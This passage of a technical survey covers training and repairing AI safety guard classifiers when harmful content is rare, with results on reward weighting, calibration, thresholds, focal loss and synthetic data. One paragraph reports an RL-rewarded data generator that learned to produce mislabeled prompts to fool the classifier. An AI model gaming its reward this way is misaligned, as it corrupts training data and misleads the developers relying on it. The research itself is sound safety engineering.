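Starting from a guard that already flags some harm helps. Most of the guards described below were fine-tuned on labeled examples before reinforcement learning. Sampling more answers or sampling more randomly also helps, but a guard that answers "unsafe" once in 1,000 tries still needs about 700 samples for an even chance of doing so at least once.

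### Rewards that make flagging worthwhile

The developer can multiply the reward for a correct verdict on a harmful exchange by a weight *w*. Flagging then yields more reward than never flagging if *t*/*f* exceeds (1 − *π*) / (*wπ*). The table gives rewards as a share of the maximum.

| Reward | Running example's guard | Never flagging | Required *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.945 | 0.963 | 26.3 |
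| Harmful exchanges count 5.1 times | 0.926 | 0.837 | 5.1 |
| Harmful exchanges count 26.3 times | 0.875 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Plain accuracy, half of each batch harmful | 0.875 | 0.500 | 1 |

As with weighted cross-entropy, a weight of 26.3 makes training maximize balanced accuracy. Balancing the batches has the same optimum, but with only 366 harmful exchanges, the developer has to repeat them or leave out most of the harmless ones.

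In GRPO, however, a weight on the reward can cancel out, because each advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of eight answers to a harmful exchange is "unsafe". If that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 2.65. Raising the reward from 1 to 26.3 scales the mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantage is still 2.65. The developer therefore has to apply the weight after this normalization. Balanced batches avoid the problem because they change the number of harmful and harmless groups.

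Another option is to have the guard state a probability of harm and reward it for accuracy. One such reward is 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Its expected value is highest when *q* is the true probability. In the running example, always stating 0% earns 0.963 on average, and always stating 3.66% earns 0.965. A guard that states 38% for the 775 suspicious exchanges and 0.8% for the rest earns 0.975. This reward therefore favors giving suspicious exchanges a higher probability, even when harm is unlikely. The differences in reward are small, though, so the guard may need many training examples to learn from them.

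### What guards trained this way report

The rewards in published guards usually cover more than the verdict. *GSPR* (2025) combines rewards for the safety label and the category of harm, and gives nothing to a reply in the wrong format. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents (models that use tools to take actions such as sending messages or changing files). The guard first selects a safety policy from a library, and its rewards cover the format, the choice of policy and the verdict. Nothing checks the reasoning, so a correct verdict with a bad explanation earns full reward.

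Rarity can also cause problems within a single answer. *MedGuardBench* (2026) trains guards for patients' medical conversations to give a verdict and mark which of 17 risk categories apply. If one category applies, a guard that marks none still gets 16 out of 17 right. To keep the many absent categories from dominating, the reward emphasizes the decisive risk when only one category applies and otherwise uses F1 on the categories. GRPO with this reward gave the highest recall on unsafe cases, but an alternative called CU gave the highest accuracy.

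*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed comparison of ways to balance the classes. Its guard, based on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, checks an agent's actions before they take effect. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, the guard flagged too many actions. Zheng, Li and colleagues then developed Balance-GRPO, which multiplies each advantage by two factors after normalization. The first corrects for class size, within preset limits, using the same inverse-frequency formula that Gu and Meng used. The second gives extra weight to whichever class currently has the lower accuracy, and this extra weight shrinks as the accuracy gap closes.

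| Training | Accuracy on safe actions | Accuracy on unsafe actions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.3% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| More safe examples (70:30) | 84.5% | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with fixed weights (1.5 safe, 0.5 unsafe) | 85.4% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 82.4% |

Balanced accuracy varies by only about two points, while recall on unsafe actions varies by 15, so the methods mostly traded one kind of error for the other. With fixed weights, the guard went from flagging too many harmless actions to missing too many unsafe ones. But when the guard protected an agent on the AgentDojo test, Balance-GRPO raised the share of harmless tasks completed to 90.7%, from 85.3% with ordinary GRPO, while successful attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

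Zheng and colleagues also started from the Qwen model without their fine-tuning. It flagged too little, catching only 22% of unsafe actions in one test while accepting 99% of safe ones. Balance-GRPO closed the gap between these two rates faster than ordinary GRPO did. But a model that catches 22% of unsafe actions still gives some "unsafe" answers that training can reward. Its verdicts on unsafe actions were also unstable, which makes a group of sampled answers more likely to contain both verdicts. In addition, the data generator made one unsafe sequence of actions for every three safe ones. The result is encouraging for guards that flag too little, but it doesn't show that GRPO can make a guard that never flags start flagging.

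### Fewer false flags and more misses

A guard can also move towards "safe" when its training data are roughly balanced. *C-Instrument* (Zhang, 2026) started with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B, a generative guard that reasons before its verdict and had received only supervised fine-tuning. Its main fault was flagging harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty.

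The new training prompts came in pairs with similar wording but different intent. In one pair, the first prompt asks what a phishing email looks like, and the second asks for help writing a convincing one. Training used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and a penalty of 0.2 for an invalid format. The software dropped groups of sampled answers that all agreed. Zhang chose a reasoning guard partly because its sampled answers vary more than those of a guard that gives only a verdict, so there is more to learn from.

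The main test was XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, many of which share trigger words. The guard's false positive rate there fell from 22.4% to 12.8%. Its misses barely changed on XSTest but rose on other test sets.

| Test prompts | False positive rate, before → after | Share of harmful prompts missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
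| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| ToxicChat | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

Zhang concludes that training moved the guard along the trade-off between the two errors without making it better at telling the classes apart. The results on the adversarial prompts and ToxicChat fit this conclusion, with balanced accuracy falling by about 0.8 and 2.5 points. On WildGuardTest's ordinary prompts, it rose by about 2.2 points, so the guard may have improved there. Comparing how the guard ranks prompts before and after training would help settle this, because raising the original guard's threshold might have changed the two errors in much the same way.

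The shift probably happened because the original guard's mistakes were mostly false flags. Much of the training signal would then have come from safe prompts that the guard flagged in some of its answers but not others, and each of these prompts pushed it towards answering "safe".

Accuracy alone would not have shown that the guard misses almost 50% more harmful prompts on ToxicChat. If 12.7% of the prompts are harmful, as in the version that Padhi and colleagues used, accuracy rises from 93.0% to 93.7%.

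### Guards that gain from reasoning

Reasoning can improve a guard without reinforcement learning. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write step-by-step reasoning for about 127,000 labeled examples, then fine-tuned Llama models to produce the reasoning followed by the verdicts. A second stage used *direct preference optimization*, which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs came from examples with both right and wrong sampled answers, so, as in GRPO, an example on which every answer was wrong contributed nothing. To find more usable examples, they also sampled from models trained on different parts of the data.

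For the eight-billion-parameter version, average F1 over three tasks (harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals) was 0.675 after training on the labels alone, 0.833 with reasoning and 0.840 after the second stage. Some of the large first gain comes from a weak comparison, because training only on WildGuard's labels had already given 0.789. Adding reasoning raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.80 on harmful prompts but left it at 0.80 on harmful responses. It also increased the average output from 17 to 260 tokens and the time per query from 14 to 36 milliseconds.

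*RSafe* (2025) takes a related approach, using reinforcement learning to train a guard to reason before giving its verdict. The hope is that this will also help against attacks and kinds of harm missing from the training data.

Training a guard to explain its verdicts can improve them, even when the explanation comes after the verdict. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on verdicts followed by critiques from larger models. Compared with training on labels alone, this raised average F1 over four test sets from 0.723 to 0.748 and AUPRC from 0.768 to 0.791. F1 rose most on ToxicChat, from 0.560 to 0.635, and fell slightly on BeaverTails, the source of the training data. Because the guard writes its critique after the verdict, the critiques can improve the verdict only through training. A version that gave the explanation first was less accurate on BeaverTails,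 at 78.1% compared with 81.2%.

### Why recall can fall at a strict threshold

F1 scores like these depend on the guard's default verdicts. A company that can accept very few false flags needs a stricter threshold, and reasoning often makes a guard worse at that threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning on classifying prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and on detecting hallucinations, which here means answers that the supplied documents don't support.

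They tested general chat models from the Llama and Qwen families, three models built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek-R1), and fine-tuned classifiers. For the safety task, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train any of their own classifiers, so the results are about reasoning rather than reinforcement learning.

To get a score without reasoning, they added the beginning of the verdict line to the prompt and read the next-token logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe". With reasoning, they let the model finish reasoning, then did the same. In both cases the score is the two-word softmax described earlier.

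| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on safety | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |

In the running example, a 1% false positive rate means 96 false flags. At these recalls, the guard would catch about 146 harmful exchanges without reasoning and 51 with it. Without reasoning, the ratio of recall to false positive rate would be 40, high enough for the guard to be more accurate than one that never flags. With reasoning, the ratio would be 13.8, which is too low.

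This happens because reasoning pushes scores to the extremes. Chegini and colleagues measured the probability of "unsafe" after each token of reasoning. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, it rose from 9% at the start to 99% at the end. The average over many false flags also rose steadily. Once the reasoning has concluded that a text is harmful, the verdict token mostly repeats that conclusion, so its probability measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning and no longer reflects doubt about the text itself. If three in ten sampled chains of reasoning end in "unsafe", any one chain gives a score near 0 or 1, while the average over many chains is about 0.3.

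This is how accuracy or average F1 can rise while recall at a strict threshold falls. At the default threshold, the reasoning guard caught 76.9% of harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. To reach a 1% false positive rate, the developer has to raise the threshold enough to remove about 14 of every 15 false flags. If correct and false flags had the same distribution of scores, the correct ones would disappear at the same rate, leaving a recall of about 5%. The measured recall was 13.8%, so the scores still help separate correct flags from false ones, though much less than they do without reasoning. F1 at the default threshold doesn't reveal this, because it counts a false flag with a score of 0.51 the same as one with a score of 0.99.

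The size of the loss varies. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, so most of the gap appeared during fine-tuning. Reasoning sometimes helps, as on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, where it raised QwQ-32B's recall at the same false positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model made few false flags there even at the default threshold, so there were fewer confident mistakes to remove.

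Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 doesn't solve the problem. At a 1% false positive rate across the safety sets, QwQ-32B's stated confidence gave a recall of 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without. The scores from its verdict tokens gave 16.8% and 30.6% with the same prompts. Models tend to reuse a few round numbers, so many texts get the same score and the developer can't set the threshold finely enough. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better, raising recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning, but the model still did better overall without reasoning.

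Chegini and colleagues recommend averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning. On CovidQA, this gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, better than either mode alone. Averaging worked less well for safety. At a 1% false positive rate, Qwen2.5-32B's recall was 24.1% with reasoning, 36.1% without and 33.0% with the average, although the average had the best accuracy of the three. A developer who needs very few false flags would have done better to use that model without reasoning.

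## How can a guard that has stopped flagging be detected and repaired?

The right repair depends on whether a guard that always answers "safe" still ranks harmful exchanges above harmless ones. If it does, the developer can move the threshold; otherwise, the developer has to change the training data or the loss and retrain. The developer has to look at the scores to tell which repair is needed, because the guard answers "safe" in both cases.

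### Five checks

For a full diagnosis, the developer needs a labeled sample of exchanges that the guard didn't train on, with roughly the same share of harmful exchanges as real traffic. The developer also needs the guard's logits for both verdict words on each exchange.

The quickest check is to compare the guard's flag rate with the prevalence, the share of exchanges that are harmful. Recall can't be higher than the flag rate divided by the prevalence. If a guard flags 0.5% of exchanges and 3.66% are harmful, it catches at most 14% of the harmful exchanges, even if every flag is correct. A flag rate close to the prevalence is weak evidence that the guard works, because it may be flagging the wrong exchanges. Replies without a readable verdict need a separate count, since some software treats them as "safe".

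The next check compares the average loss on the verdict token with the loss of the best constant answer. At a prevalence *π*, that loss is

−*π* ln *π* − (1 − *π*) ln(1 − *π*),

or 0.157 in the running example. A guard with a loss near 0.157 has probably learned only the base rate. A higher loss is harder to interpret. Suppose a guard gives every harmful exchange a score of 0.1% and every harmless one 0.001%. Its ranking is perfect, but its loss is 0.25, because it is far too sure that the harmful exchanges are safe. If the developer trained with class weights, this check still needs the unweighted loss.

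Plotting one histogram of scores for harmful exchanges and another for harmless ones shows whether the two groups differ. Logits work better than probabilities here because they spread out highly confident scores, which a plot of probabilities squeezes into its two ends. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one test set with a confidence between 90% and 100%.

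The developer then summarizes the ranking with a single number, AUPRC, and compares it with the prevalence (0.037 in the running example). The developer can shuffle the labels a few hundred times and recompute AUPRC each time to see how far above the prevalence it could land by chance.

Finally, the developer runs a control set of clearly harmful exchanges through the same template and software. If these score high but the harmful exchanges from real traffic don't, the guard recognizes blatant harm but needs harder training examples. If the control exchanges score lower than harmless text, someone may have swapped the labels or read the logits at the wrong position.

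| Check | Ranking intact | Ranking lost |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Far below the prevalence | Far below the prevalence |
| Loss on the verdict token | Usually below 0.157 | About 0.157 or higher |
| Score histograms | Harmful exchanges mostly higher | The same for both groups |
| AUPRC | Well above 0.037 | About 0.037 |
| Clearly harmful control items | Score above ordinary exchanges | Score like ordinary exchanges |
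| Repair | Move the threshold or correct for the base rate | Change the training |

Many guards will fall between the two columns. For example, if a guard has an AUPRC of 0.2, lowering its threshold catches more harmful content but probably also produces many false flags. It may then be worth lowering the threshold right away and retraining as well.

### How many harmful examples a test needs

A small control set can show that a guard has collapsed, but not that it works well. If a guard flags all 20 harmful items in a test, the 95% lower bound on its recall is only about 86%, because a guard with 86% recall would still flag all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, a guard that flags none of the 20 has a 95% upper bound on recall of about 14%, which is low enough to confirm the collapse.

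To show that recall is above 99%, the developer needs the guard to flag all of 299 harmful items. If the guard flags 16 of 20, its recall could be from 56% to 94%. If it flags 293 of 366, as in the running example, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%.

These ranges apply to harmful items like those the test sampled. Recall on blatant examples will usually be higher than recall on real traffic, but finding real examples requires more labeling. To find 20 harmful exchanges in a random sample, a developer has to label about 550 at a prevalence of 3.66% and about 40,000 at 0.05%.

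### What each repair changes

All the common repairs can work with a generative guard, though some require access to its logits or its training code.

| Repair | What it changes | How to apply it to a generative guard |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuning | Which scores lead to a flag | Compare the logits of the verdict words, or add a constant to the "unsafe" logit |
| Logit adjustment after training | The same, with a constant calculated from base rates | Add the calculated constant to the "unsafe" logit |
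| Logit adjustment in the loss | The scores that the guard learns | Shift the "unsafe" logit during training but not in use |
| Oversampling | How often harmful examples appear | Repeat whole examples, including the reply |
| Undersampling | How many harmless examples remain | Leave out whole examples |
| Class weights | The influence of each harmful example | Multiply the loss on the verdict token when "unsafe" is correct |
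| Focal loss | The influence of easy examples | Multiply the loss on the verdict token by the focal factor |
| Synthetic data | The number and variety of harmful examples | Add generated exchanges with the reply "unsafe" |

### Moving the threshold

To tune a threshold, the developer sorts the labeled validation exchanges by score and computes recall and the false positive rate at each possible cutoff. Depending on the goal, the developer then chooses the cutoff with the best F1, the highest recall at an acceptable false positive rate, or the lowest weighted error total, counting each miss as a certain number of false flags.

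The well-fitted guard described in the previous sections scores 775 suspicious exchanges at 0.38 and the rest at 0.008, so it never answers "unsafe". With any threshold between those two scores, it flags all 775 and catches 293 of the 366 harmful exchanges.

A developer whose software returns only words can sometimes get the same result by adding a constant to the logit of "unsafe", which many programs that run language models allow. Adding 3.27 makes greedy decoding flag every exchange whose score is above 3.66%. With longer reply formats, the constant should apply only at the verdict's position, or it may distort the rest of the reply.

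### Correcting for the base rate

Threshold tuning requires labeled examples from realistic traffic. *Logit adjustment* instead uses the base rates to calculate the shift. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract *τ* ln *π*ᵢ from the logit of each class *i*, where *π*ᵢ is the class's share of the training data and *τ* is 1 if the scores are accurate probabilities. In the running example, this raises the log odds of harm by 3.27, the same shift that inverse-frequency weights produce in a well-fitted guard.

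This rule treats the two classes as equally common. For any other traffic, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives a formula that subtracts the logarithm of each class's share in training and adds the logarithm of its share in deployment. If the running example's guard moves to traffic where 0.05% of exchanges are harmful, its log odds should fall by 4.33, and an exchange that scored 38% would then score 0.8%.

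Even changing the chatbot can alter the base rate of harmful responses. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 1.5% of responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were harmful, compared with 6.2% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A guard fitted to the Qwen responses would need to raise its log-odds of harm by about 1.5 for the Gemma responses.

With two classes, logit adjustment leaves the ranking of examples unchanged, just as changing the threshold does. Unlike threshold tuning, it needs only an estimate of the new prevalence and produces scores that the developer can read as probabilities.

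The correction works only if the original scores were accurate probabilities, as *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses. A guard with limited capacity may also have learned a base rate that differs from the one in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* therefore estimates the base rate from the model's own predictions. If a guard's scores average 1% on its training exchanges, of which 3.66% are harmful, the shift that treats both classes as equally common is 4.60, not 3.27.

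Correcting the base rate also assumes that harmful content looks the same in deployment as in training, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out. If the guard was trained on crude requests and real users phrase theirs carefully, the right base rate won't help it recognize the careful ones.

### Making the scores more accurate

Guards often fail the first of these conditions. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine generative guards on 12 datasets. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the *expected calibration error*. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. A guard can be poorly calibrated and still give good verdicts. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 and a calibration error of 35%.

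They also tried corrections that need no retraining. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a constant fitted on labeled data, and it helped most with responses. But it can't repair a guard that never flags at a 50% threshold, because dividing a negative logit by a positive number leaves it negative.

*Contextual calibration* worked better for prompts and needs no labeled data. The developer runs the template with a meaningless text such as "N/A" in place of the exchange, and uses the result to cancel the guard's preference for one verdict word. If the meaningless text scores 1%, the correction adds 4.6 to every logit, which raises that text's score to 50%. This can make a guard that had stopped flagging start again, but it will then flag every exchange that scores higher than the meaningless text, which may be far too many.

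### Building the correction into the loss

Menon and colleagues also describe a version of logit adjustment for training. In the running example, the developer subtracts 3.27 from the log odds before computing the loss, but not when the guard is in use. The subtraction accounts for the base rate, so the guard's logits only need to reflect the evidence in the content. At a threshold of 50%, the trained guard classifies content as if harmful and harmless content were equally common.

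They present this as an improvement on class weights, which have little effect once a network fits its training data perfectly. With two classes, the advantage may be small. The adjusted loss on a harmful exchange is ln(1 + 26.3*e*^(−*z*)), where *z* is the guard's own logit. Once *z* is large, this is almost exactly 26.3 times the ordinary loss, so the adjustment acts much like a class weight and its effect should also fade with long training.

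Corrections add up, so developers need to track them. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested an image classifier on 100 classes, the largest of which had 100 times as many examples as the smallest. Resampling to equal class sizes gave 45.8% accuracy, logit adjustment gave 47.2%, and both together gave 45.0%. The combination was best on rare classes, but its accuracy on common ones was 48.7%, at least 13 points lower than with either method alone. In the running example, two full corrections would shift the log odds by 6.5, and the guard would flag any exchange with more than a 0.14% chance of being harmful.

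### Repeating or removing examples

Suppose a developer wants 20% of the training exchanges to be harmful. With *oversampling*, each of the 366 harmful exchanges appears about 6.6 times. With *undersampling*, the developer keeps all 366 and only 1,464 of the 9,634 harmless ones. Both methods multiply the odds of harm by 6.6. If the guard fits the data well, the 775 suspicious exchanges score 0.80 instead of 0.38, and greedy decoding flags them.

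Oversampling harmful exchanges to 20% of the data has the same average effect as a class weight of 6.6, but makes the training steps less noisy. About 30% of batches of 32 drawn from the original data contain no harmful exchange, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 after oversampling. However, the guard sees the same 366 harmful texts repeatedly and may memorize them.

Undersampling avoids the repetition and speeds up training, but in this example it throws away 85% of the harmless exchanges, including ones that look harmful and could teach the guard to avoid false flags. A compromise is to remove mainly easy harmless exchanges, such as the lentil soup recipe. The remaining harmless exchanges are then no longer a random sample, so the formula for base rates doesn't apply and the developer has to set the threshold using real traffic.

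### Weighting the verdict token

Adding class weights to a generative guard requires a small code change. The developer multiplies the loss on the verdict token by the chosen weight when the correct word is "unsafe" and by 1 when it is "safe", and multiplies the loss on the template tokens by 0. Mishra and colleagues computed the loss for their generative guards on the decision tokens only.

When a vocabulary splits a verdict word into several tokens, the weight belongs on the first token that differs between the verdicts, since the tokens after it are easy to predict.

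### Focal loss

*Focal loss* reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that find objects in pictures. Such a program checks around 100,000 locations per image, and only a few contain an object. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer, the loss is

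−(1 − *p*)^*γ* ln *p*.

With *γ* at 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues got the best results with *γ* = 2, which removes almost all the influence of the thousands of easy harmless exchanges. If a guard gives a harmless exchange a 90% probability of being safe, the extra factor is 0.1², or 0.01, and the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001. If it gives a harmful exchange only a 10% probability of being harmful, the factor is 0.81, and the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.87.

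However, focal loss alone doesn't make a silent guard flag. It pulls the best scores towards 50% without moving them across it. In the running example, the best constant answer rises from 3.66% to about 23%, and the score of the 775 suspicious exchanges rises from 0.38 to about 0.45, so greedy decoding still outputs "safe" for all of them. To get flags, a developer has to add a class weight, as Lin and colleagues did in their experiments, or lower the threshold.

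Focal loss may still help the guard learn a better ranking, because it focuses training on difficult exchanges. Mislabeled exchanges also look difficult, so it focuses on them as well.

Lin and colleagues also set the final layer so that the model initially gave the rare class a probability of about 1%, which made early training more stable with both losses. In the running example, a developer could start a classification head's logit at −3.27, which matches the base rate, so the head wouldn't have to learn that rate in its first training steps.

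### Adding synthetic examples

A language model can write new harmful exchanges, which adds variety that repeating the same 366 does not. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model with a classification head. They generated up to a million prompts, using models without safety training to write the unsafe half.

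Adding more synthetic prompts didn't always help. On ToxicChat, 100,000 of them raised AUPRC from 0.44 to 0.67, but a million gave only 0.56. On WildGuard's test set, AUPRC was highest without any synthetic prompts.

Filtering the synthetic prompts helped more. Ilin and colleagues compared each synthetic prompt's internal representation with those of real ToxicChat prompts and removed the synthetic prompts that resembled none of the real ones. AUPRC on ToxicChat rose from 0.56 to 0.79, and F1 from 0.55 to 0.77. Because the filter favoured prompts like those in the test, the gain on other traffic could be smaller. The method also needs some real prompts for the comparison.

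Another experiment shows why a developer should check the ranking before judging a repair. Ilin and colleagues trained the classifier further on 10,000 generated prompts meant to be difficult. On ToxicChat, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but AUPRC, which measures the ranking, rose from 0.74 to 0.78, so a new threshold might have restored the F1.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for prompts that the classifier got wrong. The generator learned to write unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, so the classifier trained on false labels. After two rounds, F1 was 0.47 and AUPRC was 0.69. The labels of generated examples therefore need checking, especially if the generator is rewarded for writing difficult ones.

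One of their selection steps would be dangerous when harmful examples are rare. To remove likely label errors, it discards the 20% of examples on which a small model has the highest loss. In the running example, a model that has learned only the base rate has a loss of 3.31 on every harmful exchange and 0.04 on every harmless one, so this step would delete all 366 harmful exchanges.

### Five classifiers on the same rare harm

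Mishra and colleagues (October 2026) applied several of these repairs to guards, using data with a realistic share of harmful exchanges. They collected about 6,000 prompts, including harmful instructions, prompt injections and ordinary requests, and had seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answer each one. After dropping 56 responses without a clear label, they had 41,944 exchanges, of which 1,535 were harmful. They used 29,710 exchanges for training, 5,236 for validation and 6,998 for testing. No prompt appeared in both the training and test data.

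The five classifiers were the encoders Prompt Guard 2 and DeBERTa, the generative guards Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and LAYA, which combines an encoder with a small decision head. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the encoders and LAYA. They fine-tuned the two generative guards using LoRA, with the original weights compressed.

One of the six strategies was ordinary cross-entropy, and two others changed the loss, one with class weights and one with focal loss. Two more raised the harmful share of the training data to 20%, by repeating harmful exchanges or by dropping harmless ones. The last was weighted oversampling. For each classifier, they kept the strategy with the highest validation recall, using F1 to choose between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of each other. They then set the threshold to give the best F1 on the validation data.

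| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Standard cross-entropy | 0.076 | 0.683 | 64% | 76% | 0.695 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 61% | 75% | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.252 | 0.885 | 75% | 88% | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 58% | 76% | 0.655 |
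| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 60% | 72% | 0.654 |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking of every classifier. Each ended with a precision above 50%, so it made fewer errors than a program that never flags. Llama Guard 3 was clearly the best, with a 95% confidence interval for AUPRC of 0.84 to 0.93. The intervals of the other four overlap, and Mishra and colleagues don't rank them. In the running example, a guard with Llama Guard's results would catch about 321 harmful exchanges and raise 104 false flags, compared with 293 and 482 for the original guard.

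The study gives little help in choosing a strategy. Its table shows only the best strategy for each classifier, so weighted loss appears only with Llama Guard and focal loss only with LAYA. Llama Guard's lead could come from the weighted loss, the model's size or its earlier training as a guard. Four different strategies won across the five classifiers, so no single strategy won consistently.

The selection rule also favors recall heavily over precision. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so the rule would select it unless another strategy came within 0.02 of that and had a higher F1. The paper doesn't say which threshold was used to compare recall. At a fixed threshold of 50%, weights and oversampling have an advantage because they raise the scores, even if they don't improve how the classifier ranks examples.

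Because the thresholds were tuned, the results also don't show whether any version had stopped flagging entirely under greedy decoding. The flag rate at a 50% threshold for each combination of classifier and strategy would show this. Mishra and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers could calculate these rates.

Finally, all the labels, including those in the test set, come from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two people checked 1,050 exchanges. The model agreed with the first person on 95% and with the second on 93%, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. But the two people applied different thresholds for harm. The first marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the second marked 103, while the model marked 163.

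Those 163 are about 16% of the checked exchanges, far above the corpus's 3.66%, so the checked exchanges can't be a simple random sample of the corpus. This matters because when harm is rare, harmless exchanges wrongly marked as harmful make up a larger share of the harmful labels. If the model wrongly marked 1% of the corpus's harmless exchanges as harmful, those errors would make up about a quarter of its harmful labels. The classifiers may therefore have learned to repeat some of this model's labeling errors.

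### Rare classes in German tweets

The training data for GermEval 2026, a competition for classifying German text, were also severely imbalanced. They consisted of 23,829 tweets from a right-wing extremist network, and the four tasks covered calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, violence and defamation. The most common class made up 87% to 97% of the examples, depending on the task. Only 27 tweets glorified violence, compared with 15,901 that contained no violent statement.

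The competition used *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, which weights rare and common classes equally. On the violence task, always choosing the most common class would give 97% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 16%.

*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the system that won all four tasks. Nine fine-tuned language models vote on each tweet. Some have a classification head trained with focal loss (*γ* = 2) and inverse-frequency weights. Others write the label as text and were trained with plain cross-entropy. The system's macro-F1 scores were 89.6% for calls to action, 71.6% for the democratic order, 54.8% for violence and 83.0% for defamation.

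Before training, Steigerwald and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 2,634 synthetic tweets for the rare classes, at most three for each real tweet. This raised the share of violence-related tweets in that task from 3.2% to 11.5%. They didn't measure how much the synthetic tweets helped.

The team also trained some models without the most common class, "nothing", to make them better at telling the rare classes apart. Because such a model can never answer "nothing", the system gives it only three of the nine votes, so it affects the result only when the other six are divided. One version still flagged too much on the democracy task. As a safeguard, the team discarded any system that chose "nothing" much less often than the training data would suggest. This is the flag-rate check used to catch too much flagging instead of too little.

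The models that generated their labels as text didn't collapse, even with an unweighted loss. On the violence task, every training run scored at least 41% in cross-validation, compared with 16% for always giving the same answer. The synthetic tweets and the training schedule may have helped. Most of these models trained for up to ten epochs, and the team kept the epoch with the best macro-F1, so it would have chosen a version that predicted the rare classes over one that ignored them.

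The clearest sign of collapse is in a classification head on the largest model, which has 128 billion parameters. The team trained this head on the democracy task five times, each time on a different four-fifths of the data. Four runs had a macro-F1 between 59% and 71%, and the fifth had 24%. Always choosing the most common class would give about 23%, so the fifth head had probably stopped recognizing almost all the rare classes, despite its focal loss and class weights.

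## Which design does better on the same data?

When a classification head and a generative guard start from the same base model and train on the same examples, they perform about equally well. In the only closely matched comparison on safety data, Alderete and colleagues measured a difference of less than one percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. Other choices, such as the type of base model and the learning rate, changed accuracy more. But most of their training prompts were unsafe, so the result is weak evidence about which design works better when harm is rare.

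### Why most comparisons can't isolate the design

Published guards differ in their base model, training data, labels and tuning, as well as in how they give a verdict, so testing one against another shows which works better on the test set, but not why.

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared encoders that had classification heads with the generative guards Llama Guard 3 and 4, and with chat models prompted to act as judges. The encoders differed from the other models in size, pretraining and training data. Their training labels came from a majority vote of seven judges that included both versions of Llama Guard, so the encoders had learned partly from models they were compared with. The judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. Dropping the contested examples raised the score to about 0.81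 but removed 45% of the data.

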